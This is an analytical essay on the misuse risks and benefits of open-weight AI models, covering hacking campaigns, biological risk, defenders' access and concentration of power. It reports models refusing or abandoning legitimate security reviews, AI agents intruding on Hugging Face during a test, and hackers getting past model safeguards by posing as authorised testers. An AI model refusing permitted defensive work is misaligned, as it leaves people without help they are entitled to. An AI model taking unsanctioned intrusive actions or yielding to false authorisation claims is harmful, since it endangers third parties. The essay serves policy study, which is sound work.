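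This evidence is stronger than most evidence on other kinds of misuse because it includes real incidents with identifiable victims. Kapoor and colleagues also worried that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police who investigate such material. They write of "vast amounts" of altered sexual images from open models without giving a total, so the added harm is real but its size is uncertain.

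Nobody can take back the general image models that people have already downloaded, but Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible to stop the distribution of versions tailored to making these images, and of the images themselves. A rule against distributing either would barely affect law-abiding users, so the slogan is a poor objection to it even though some offenders would keep their copies.

### Which models do hackers use?

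In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the work with an open model.

Hackers now use AI for much more than finding flaws. The security firm CrowdStrike studied four groups that had left the servers running their AI tools open to anyone on the internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the groups attacked between May and August, mostly using Claude models but also DeepSeek's. One group compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Another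 broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly using Claude Opus 4.8, which it accessed through a proxy service in China.

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be authorised security testers. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a closed developer can't easily distinguish a criminal looking for flaws from a professional doing the same job. The groups' success weakens the case that keeping a model closed prevents misuse. But the groups also moved between models to exploit differences in their safeguards, so an open-weight model may be useful to someone who works mostly with Claude and needs help with tasks that Claude refuses.

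A larger campaign in October relied mainly on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group that used the open-source program ARTEX to coordinate DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike found a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East and extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. No government or victim had publicly confirmed this when Bot Mutiny's article appeared.

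It isn't clear that published weights made any difference to this campaign. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells access to them, and the public accounts don't establish which Vapor Panda used. If the group paid for DeepSeek's own service, it could have done the same even if DeepSeek had never published a model. A group working for the Chinese state might also be able to get a Chinese company's model without the company publishing it.

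Price may matter more. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that groups with simple tools still broke into numerous organisations, and that the number of tokens attackers can pay for is the main limit on a campaign's size. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone (Trent, 2026, *ARTEX at Scale*). At the prices in the UK AI Security Institute's network test, that many tokens would cost about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison is rough, because V4-Pro got less far in that test and the accounts don't identify the DeepSeek model that Vapor Panda used. A state could easily pay either price, but a small gang attacking hundreds of organisations would notice the difference.

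Other evidence points mostly towards closed models. Cisco's security researchers studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed, and found that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models (first reported in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* says the researchers found no elaborate tricks for evading safeguards.

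The security company ThreatDown (2026) examined AI services sold to criminals. Most were jailbroken versions of mainstream models, legitimate services resold at a higher price, or scams that took customers' money and disappeared. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were "vanishingly rare", which fits the high cost of training. Companies that unwittingly supplied this market included Anthropic and xAI as well as DeepSeek.

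A few reports describe hackers who preferred an open-weight model. VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* describes malware called LAMEHUG, which sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Hugging Face for help surveying victims' computers and collecting documents, and links this use to the Russian group Fancy Bear. The malware apparently used a hosted copy, which a hosting company can monitor or switch off. Callahan (2026), in *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails*, reports that another hacker tried Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several other tools before choosing DeepSeek for its weak safeguards. The article appears to be machine-written and needs confirmation, but if accurate, it would be direct evidence that closed models' refusals push attackers towards open ones.

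### Why these sources undercount open models

Companies can see misuse of their own services, but nobody monitors a model on a private machine. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes state-backed groups, criminals and spyware vendors using Claude because that is the use Anthropic can observe. It presents the most notable cases, so it can't show what typical misuse looks like. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept hackers away, or hackers may have found cheaper models good enough. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that the four groups used older models in almost all cases, and that legitimate users do the same to save money.

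Logs that hackers expose by mistake avoid the first problem, since no AI company decides what researchers see. But they cover only hackers careless enough to expose them. Cisco's material also included histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, tools that mainly run closed models, which helps explain why closed models dominated.

| Evidence | How researchers got it | Models they found | What it is likely to miss |
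|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Records of its own service | Claude | Every other company's models |
| Cisco Talos, August | Logs that hackers exposed | Mostly closed | Careful hackers |
| CrowdStrike's four groups, May to August | Servers that hackers exposed | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Careful hackers |
| CrowdStrike on Vapor Panda, October | Monitoring and an exposed server | Mainly DeepSeek | Whether the hackers used downloaded weights |
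| ThreatDown, July | A survey of criminal storefronts | Resold or jailbroken mainstream models | People who run their own copies |

Saxe argued in June that hackers had avoided closed models because providers log every request, which can later reveal an attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed that worry and would soon lead to a black market in private access to open-weight models. A reader replied that DeepSeek's V4 models were already powerful, yet criminals hadn't adopted them as widely as Claude Code. The reader suggested this was because big models were hard to run privately, and renting them from a host again exposed users to monitoring. Both explanations are plausible. Saxe's implies that much open-weight misuse is hidden, while the reader's implies that there has been less of it than people fear.

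Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. This shows a large demand for models that don't refuse. But the figures don't show how much harm the models have done, because novelists and security researchers want them too, and one person or program can download the same file many times.

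### The six steps applied to hacking

The table applies the method of Kapoor and colleagues to AI that finds software flaws and uses them to break into networks.

| Step | What is known in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Criminals and state groups direct AI agents in real break-ins | The hackers who hide their tools best |
| 2. Existing risk | Closed models and ordinary hacking tools do much of the same work | An estimate of the attacks that would have happened anyway |
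| 3. Existing defences | Software updates, and security programs that Vapor Panda's agents steered around | How many organisations have them, especially small ones |
| 4. Added risk | GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits, and its safeguards are easy to remove | A serious attack that clearly depended on published weights |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Whether they fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them |
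| 6. Assumptions | Private use goes unseen | Any reliable estimate of how common it is |

The first step has the best evidence. The fourth step matters most for deciding whether to publish a model, but the evidence for it is limited to tests of what models can do and a few cases of hackers using DeepSeek. There is no comparison with what those hackers would have done without DeepSeek.

The low estimate of 2024 was also based on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. That assumption has since become doubtful, because the June order took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, and GLM-5.3 later gave everyone an ability that only selected companies had in April.

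### The missing attacks after GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had reason to conclude in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the hacking ability available to malicious actors. Blanco (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* that in one day, with less than an hour of supervision by an expert at Anthropic, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and chained them into a web page that could read visitors' files. Developers had also published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days of its release.

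Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that the predicted disaster hadn't happened. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of capability that led people to call Mythos Preview a cyberweapon, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself in April. He thought this would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than created a new level of danger. In his view, the people warning about open-weight models had made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

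When critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he cited examples from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Blanco replies that an attack can take place without anyone linking it to a particular model. Victims can rarely tell from an intruder's commands which model wrote them. CrowdStrike could name DeepSeek in the Vapor Panda campaign because the attackers had exposed records of their agents' work, and even then the second model remained unidentified. Investigations also take time. CrowdStrike published its findings on the four groups in late October, at least two months after the attacks.

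The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none happened if the public would probably have heard about them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals have carried out serious attacks with GLM-5.3. If the public had a 20 per cent chance of hearing about such attacks within six weeks, six weeks without reports should lower that estimate only to about 44 per cent. If the chance of hearing were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why Lambert's evidence is good against the fear of hackers shutting down power grids or hospitals across a country, which everyone would notice. It is poor evidence against less visible harm, such as a spy reading a ministry's email or a gang working through its victims somewhat faster, which could go unnoticed for months.

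The release of GLM-5.3 isn't enough to support his claim about publishing Mythos in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. That head start may partly explain the calm that followed, and defenders wouldn't have had it if criminals had got Mythos on the first day.

#### What happened afterwards

Two weeks after Lambert's article, companies disclosed so many serious flaws within 48 hours that people called it "Black October". One, in the PHP language that runs much of the web, let attackers run their own commands on a server without logging in. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written summary of a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's models had found the PHP flaws in August and that the finders kept them secret until a fix was ready. It also cites a count by Joshua Achiam in which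 only 4 of about 16 major incidents had happened that week, and the others were older discoveries made public at the same time. Much of Black October was therefore defenders' work, though it left many organisations rushing to install updates.

Some real attacks did follow or come to light, but none of these accounts links one to GLM-5.3. Vapor Panda's campaign began on 17 October. Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft blamed another China-aligned group for using ARTEX against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, at about 2,900 login attempts a minute. The summary doesn't identify the model. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

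On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive and disruptive change that software companies face. He added that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, since a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

CrowdStrike's cases offer some support for this. Meyers said the four groups used no new exploits and succeeded because of basic security failures that their victims could have prevented. If most attackers don't need new exploits, GLM-5.3's ability to build them may change less than Anthropic feared. But organisations with these failures are still at risk, because a cheaper and weaker model can search for them at scale.

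### Biological misuse

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved greatly since then. In the March 2026 study that Zhang describes, they made beginners' answers to biosecurity questions far more accurate.

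The newer study is better evidence about today's models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing weights. To do that, a study would have to compare people using an open-weight model with its refusals removed to people using a closed model with its safeguards on. It would also have to test laboratory work.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models came closer to measuring marginal risk, and suggested that gpt-oss added little risk in biology. But later releases are stronger, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's sensitive biology tasks, so a beginner might get whatever help it can give without having to remove any safeguards.

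Counting past incidents provides some evidence about hacking but is much less useful for biological attacks. A biological attack would be rare even if published models had doubled its likelihood, so a few years without one would be unsurprising either way. One successful attack could also kill more people than all the hacking described above, so governments have to rely largely on tests when making decisions about the biological abilities of new models.

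## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

People who defend computers can use published models too. If wide access helps them more than it helps attackers, restricting access could raise total harm even though it keeps a model from some criminals. For software, wide access will probably favour defenders eventually, but only once they can fix flaws nearly as fast as AI finds them. In spring 2026 they were fixing flaws much more slowly than that. There is much less reason to expect that wide access will ever favour defence against biological weapons.

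### Zuckerberg's case and Wroe's reply

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he says, trials would be fairer than they are today. He likewise argues that every computer system would be more secure if everyone had superhuman hacking ability.

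Zuckerberg gives two main reasons why wide access would help defenders more. The first is that spreading security tools widely is how the world's "long tail" of small systems becomes secure. The second is that defenders will have more compute than criminals. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure".

These reasons don't fit together well. Police forces and banks can outspend a gang, but a dentist with a booking website can't, and that website is part of the long tail.

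Zuckerberg also compares open models with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. He argues that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people find and fix flaws. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) says the evidence is inconclusive on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more.

David Wroe objects in Open Forum that the comparison leaves out deliberate misuse. Volunteers can fix a bug in an open-source program, and everyone who installs the new version benefits. The worry with a model is that someone will download it, remove its safeguards and use it to attack other people. Improvements to the official version don't prevent this.

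Wroe's main objection is that even if billions of people with powerful AI would eventually keep each other in check, the world might first go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage" bad enough to permanently derail the future Zuckerberg wants.

During that period, Zuckerberg wants AI companies to commit engineers to securing critical infrastructure, and to give governments unfinished versions of new models so officials can start repairs early. He also accepts that governments may need a period of advantage in using the most advanced systems. Wroe wants everyone to have access eventually, at a pace that defenders can match. So they disagree mainly about whether the public should wait while defenders prepare. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead. A delay would also hurt Meta, since it plans to start publishing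 models again.

### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Giving everyone the same model would have a similar effect to increasing both sides' investment. Their first example is a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the enemy can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

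Their model of hacking is about zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, both at random, and defenders fix everything they find. On average, the number of flaws attackers can still use is

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If there are 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers can still use 9, because defenders have probably fixed only one of those ten. If each side finds 50, attackers can still use 25. If each side finds 90, that number falls to 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

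The turning point comes when defenders find half the flaws, even if they always put in several times as much effort as attackers. Zuckerberg's point about compute still matters, because better-equipped defenders get there sooner and leave attackers fewer flaws along the way.

The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them has mixed effects:

- Attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. This is a good argument for letting defenders use whatever model attackers have.
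- Nobody adds new flaws. In reality programmers write new code every day, so defenders win for good only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.
- Defenders fix every flaw they find. This assumption matters most in 2026.

The table shows what happens without the last assumption. The first column of results uses the published formula. The other two extend it by counting only the share of flaws that defenders fix.

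| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attackers keep, if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 46 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 | 67 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

If defenders fix half of what they find or less, the turning point never comes, and better AI for both sides keeps helping attackers.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

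In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company and its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

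Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. The company points out that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. But it also says that the system is overloaded, that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of these figures. He finds it weird that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Still, outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, most of which comes from the partners' own software rather than the sample that the security firms reviewed.

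Defenders can work much faster on code they own. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Well-funded projects can also keep up with many reports at once. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, and that developers have patched them all. Mozilla had already fixed 271 Firefox flaws that it found with Mythos Preview in the spring, so the later finds suggest that even one of the world's most closely examined programs still had undiscovered flaws.

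#### Systems that nobody updates

A fix protects people only after they install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that even the company's public models, with their safeguards off, could build attacks on flaws that already had a published fix. Anyone slow to update is therefore in more danger than before.

Many of the slowest defenders are organisations that people depend on. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes water utilities, power companies and local governments that protect ageing systems with few staff and little money. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that these organisations lack time. If the maker of a pump controller stopped issuing updates years ago, finding another flaw in it mostly helps attackers. The utility has to isolate or replace the controller, and access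 to a model doesn't provide the money to do that.

#### The cost of an attack, and whether one success is enough

Cheap attacks can cancel out better defences. Suppose each attempt on a company has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If the company makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, but AI lets the attacker afford ten times as many, the chance is still 63 per cent. Attempts have become cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro needed about $42 of computing for each successful attack on a simulated network.

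Most attacks take several more steps after the intruder gets in, though, and defenders can stop the intruder by noticing any one of them. An intruder with a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each of ten steps has only a 35 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. AI can help by watching for unusual activity at all hours, which few small organisations can pay people to do.

A single successful attack also does more damage to some targets than to others. A shop with good backups can recover from ransomware in days, but a hospital can't make stolen medical records private again. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for systems that can recover from a break-in.

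### Why biology is different

Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons because history offers little evidence of how likely an attack is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wants developers to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to restrict the physical production of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. That would be too late for a model whose weights were already public.

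Wroe argues that if the most dangerous use of AI needs an exception, a balance of power can't be very reliable protection against hacking either. This doesn't quite follow, because the two dangers differ. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months or longer to develop, and then health workers have to give it to each person separately. Far fewer people need dangerous biological knowledge for defence than need hacking knowledge, and a developer could vet the vaccine laboratories and public health agencies that need it.

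The exception weakens Zuckerberg's broader principle that spreading power widely makes people safe. Whether it makes them safe depends on what people can do with that power and how quickly others can repair the damage.

### When closed models refused to help

The best-documented case of a defender needing an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its responders first tried using leading closed models to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker.

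Hugging Face's team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face still didn't know whose model the attacker had used, but the attacker clearly hadn't had to follow anyone's usage policy.

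Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. The company adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

Zuckerberg cites this case as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face says GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, but doesn't credit it with the repairs. The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else controls. It is weaker evidence about small organisations, most of which don't have the hardware for a model of this size. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would do for the "little guys and gals". Renting GLM-5.2 from a hosting company would solve the hardware problem, but the victim would have to send its logs to an outsider.

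Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-education company Coursera, had a similar experience soon afterwards. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, his team's open-source program. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

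The refusal may have a benefit, because the provider can't easily tell whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so a criminal could submit the same files with the same request and use the results to attack the people who run the program. But once GLM-5.2 is free to download, the criminal can get a similar review without asking Anthropic or OpenAI. The refusal then slows Ng's team down and protects users only from flaws that the open-weight models would miss.

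Ng doesn't want to abolish safeguards either. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), he accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he compares AI to a hammer and argues that its safety depends mostly on how people use it.

### How trusted access works

Trusted access is meant to solve the problem that Hugging Face and Ng ran into by checking who the users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI shifting its emphasis in April from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

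| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals doing legitimate work | Claude without certain safeguards against hacking |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 200 organisations by June, chosen by Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Verified defenders | OpenAI's main models with fewer filters |
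| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations with more sensitive work | Specialised hacking models |

An identity check directly addresses a tactic described in CrowdStrike's report, in which hackers got past safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals can verify their identity online for OpenAI's programme and companies can apply through a representative.

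Passing the check doesn't guarantee much help. When OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August, it tested how often the models answered requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them and the Daybreak Blue version 2 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, answered 95 per cent. Blue removes the filters around the model, so its remaining refusals presumably come from its training. Blue may still be useful for routine defence, but someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable has to get into Red.

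#### Who gets in and who is left out

Anthropic chose its partners by how many people depend on them. It added about 150 organisations in June and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

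It also leaves out nearly everyone who will need the most advanced tools. Anthropic expects that group to include hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, so its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so the public can't judge its choices.

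Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States. The list includes India, Japan and much of western Europe but no country in Africa or Latin America. The hackers CrowdStrike studied went after healthcare organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. Defenders there still benefit when Glasswing's partners fix software that they use, but they can't use Mythos Preview to examine their own networks.

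OpenAI has given more people access, and by September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It then promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months, mostly for utilities, local governments, small banks and other organisations with little money for security. Security companies can also build Daybreak's models into their products, which may be the most realistic way to reach a business with no security staff. Later in September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to protect civilian infrastructure.

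All these defenders depend on continued permission from a company and its government. In June, a Commerce Department order ended vetted partners' Glasswing-style access to Mythos 5 overnight.

### Did the rules change after the Hugging Face case?

OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme soon after discovering that its own models had caused the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

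OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, three weeks later. Axios links the expansion to defenders' general complaints about refusals, so the incident may have hastened it without being the main cause. OpenAI relaxed the rules for people it had vetted. Ng's team, as ordinary users, still met refusals after the intrusion. A company that first applies for access while an intruder is in its network could lose hours it needs.

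OpenAI put tighter conditions on its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber. When it announced the model on 5 November, it limited access to some Daybreak Red customers and, as Johnson reports, added identity checks and more monitoring. OpenAI also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so that a company using it to test its own network is less likely to end up attacking someone else's.

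### How long a head start lasts

Trusted access keeps defenders ahead only until attackers can download a comparable model, which takes four to seven months by AISI's July estimate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, calls this period a "defender's window" and describes the advantage as potentially temporary. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that governments no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious actors. He infers this from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries.

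If that is right, the best use of the head start is to fix the most widely used software first and give many more defenders access before it ends. Saxe argues that the strongest models should reach security teams and the companies that supply them, even if attackers sometimes get access too. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model partly supports that view. More defenders with good tools leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but only to the extent that someone fixes the flaws the defenders find. A programme that pays for repairs as well as searches would therefore do more good than one that only provides access.

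Some defenders will still prefer their own copy of a model. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Members objected that OpenAI might use their work to train a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. That kind of monitoring makes trusted access safer than publishing weights, but it also requires security researchers to show OpenAI work that they could keep private with their own copy of GLM-5.2.

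## What if the "bad guys" are governments or large companies?

A company or its government can withdraw even vetted defenders' access to a closed model. People who distrust both fear that rules on AI would reserve the strongest models for those institutions. Others worry about foreign governments, and argue that a country that restrains its own developers lets a rival, usually China, take the lead. The fact that criminals depend on law-abiding developers doesn't address either worry, because neither is about criminals.

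### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made the argument about concentrated power in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to proposals to make developers of the most powerful models meet safety standards or obtain a licence. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse any of them. To prevent misuse, he argues, a company would have to deny people access to the model itself and offer them only a narrow, supervised service. The company's own staff would still have the full model, and would become extremely powerful if AI did.

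Everyone else would then try to catch up. Rich companies and governments would train their own models, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, and less scrupulous groups would steal one through bribery or blackmail. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the companies with the best models, or in the government departments that decide who gets access. A licensing board would have the final say over who could build the technology. Howard thought this could make the board the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for the companies it was supposed to control.

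He would still regulate risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and make organisations disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. But he objects to rules on development, reasoning that "models cannot cause harm without being used". The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this reasoning, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test, and most of them ran on a model the company never intended to release. If a test counts as use, rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory.

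Howard also describes forces that would concentrate power even without regulation. Companies with the best models can use them to build better ones, and Google has more data than anyone else and designs its own chips. Training a frontier model now costs several times his 2023 figure, although the United States never introduced the licences he feared. Leaving AI unregulated therefore does not protect against a few companies controlling it.

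### Zuckerberg's single superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He thinks researchers could not make a single such system benevolent, however much time they had, because people's values conflict and the system would have to put some of them ahead of others. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons, since no other system could then check them.

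He worries particularly about AI that improves itself. He suggests such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, so a company with a small share of the world's computing could have more intelligence than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader becomes *L* times as efficient and everyone else *R* times. The leader then has more than all the others combined if its share of the world's computing is above *R* / (*L* + *R*).

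| Leader's gain in efficiency | Everyone else's gain | Share of computing the leader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 9% |
| 100 times | None | 1% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50 times | 33% |

The danger depends heavily on how quickly others copy the leader's discoveries. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, which would make a lasting monopoly less likely.

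Publishing weights would only partly help. Other people could run the leader's finished model, and even use it for their own AI research, but they couldn't learn from the weights how the leader had trained it, and they would need enormous amounts of computing power to compete. Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build so much computing capacity that they can use some of it for self-improving AI and leave most of it for the public. The public would then depend on a few very large companies to check one another, which is close to what Howard feared.

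Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, agrees that concentrated power over AI is terrifying, but objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the systems, not whether anyone can control them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Zuckerberg's answer is that people won't adopt AI agents they can't trust, so by the time billions of people use them, developers will have worked out how to make them serve their users. But ChatGPT was already one of the world's most popular products when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so companies can evidently win huge numbers of customers without being able to control their most capable models.

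### Would closed models leave everyone else powerless?

A company can keep a model's weights private and still let the public use it. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people by June 2026 without giving them the weights. Someone who wants a tutor or help with programming gets most of the benefit from a closed model. But the company sets the price, decides what to refuse and can withdraw the service.

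That lets the company hold back its competitors as well as criminals. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu accuse Anthropic of reducing its most advanced model's abilities when people use it to improve someone else's model. They also call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, with open-weight models as the only counterweight. "Duopoly" is an exaggeration because Google also sells leading closed models, but three companies still leave customers with few choices.

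Open-weight models widen the choice, though mostly for organisations. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A university or a medium-sized company might afford that, or might run a model more slowly on cheaper machines. Nearly everyone else has to rent from a hosting company, though they can switch hosts. Publishing the weights therefore spreads control from a few companies to perhaps thousands of organisations, a considerable improvement but much less than giving it to everyone.

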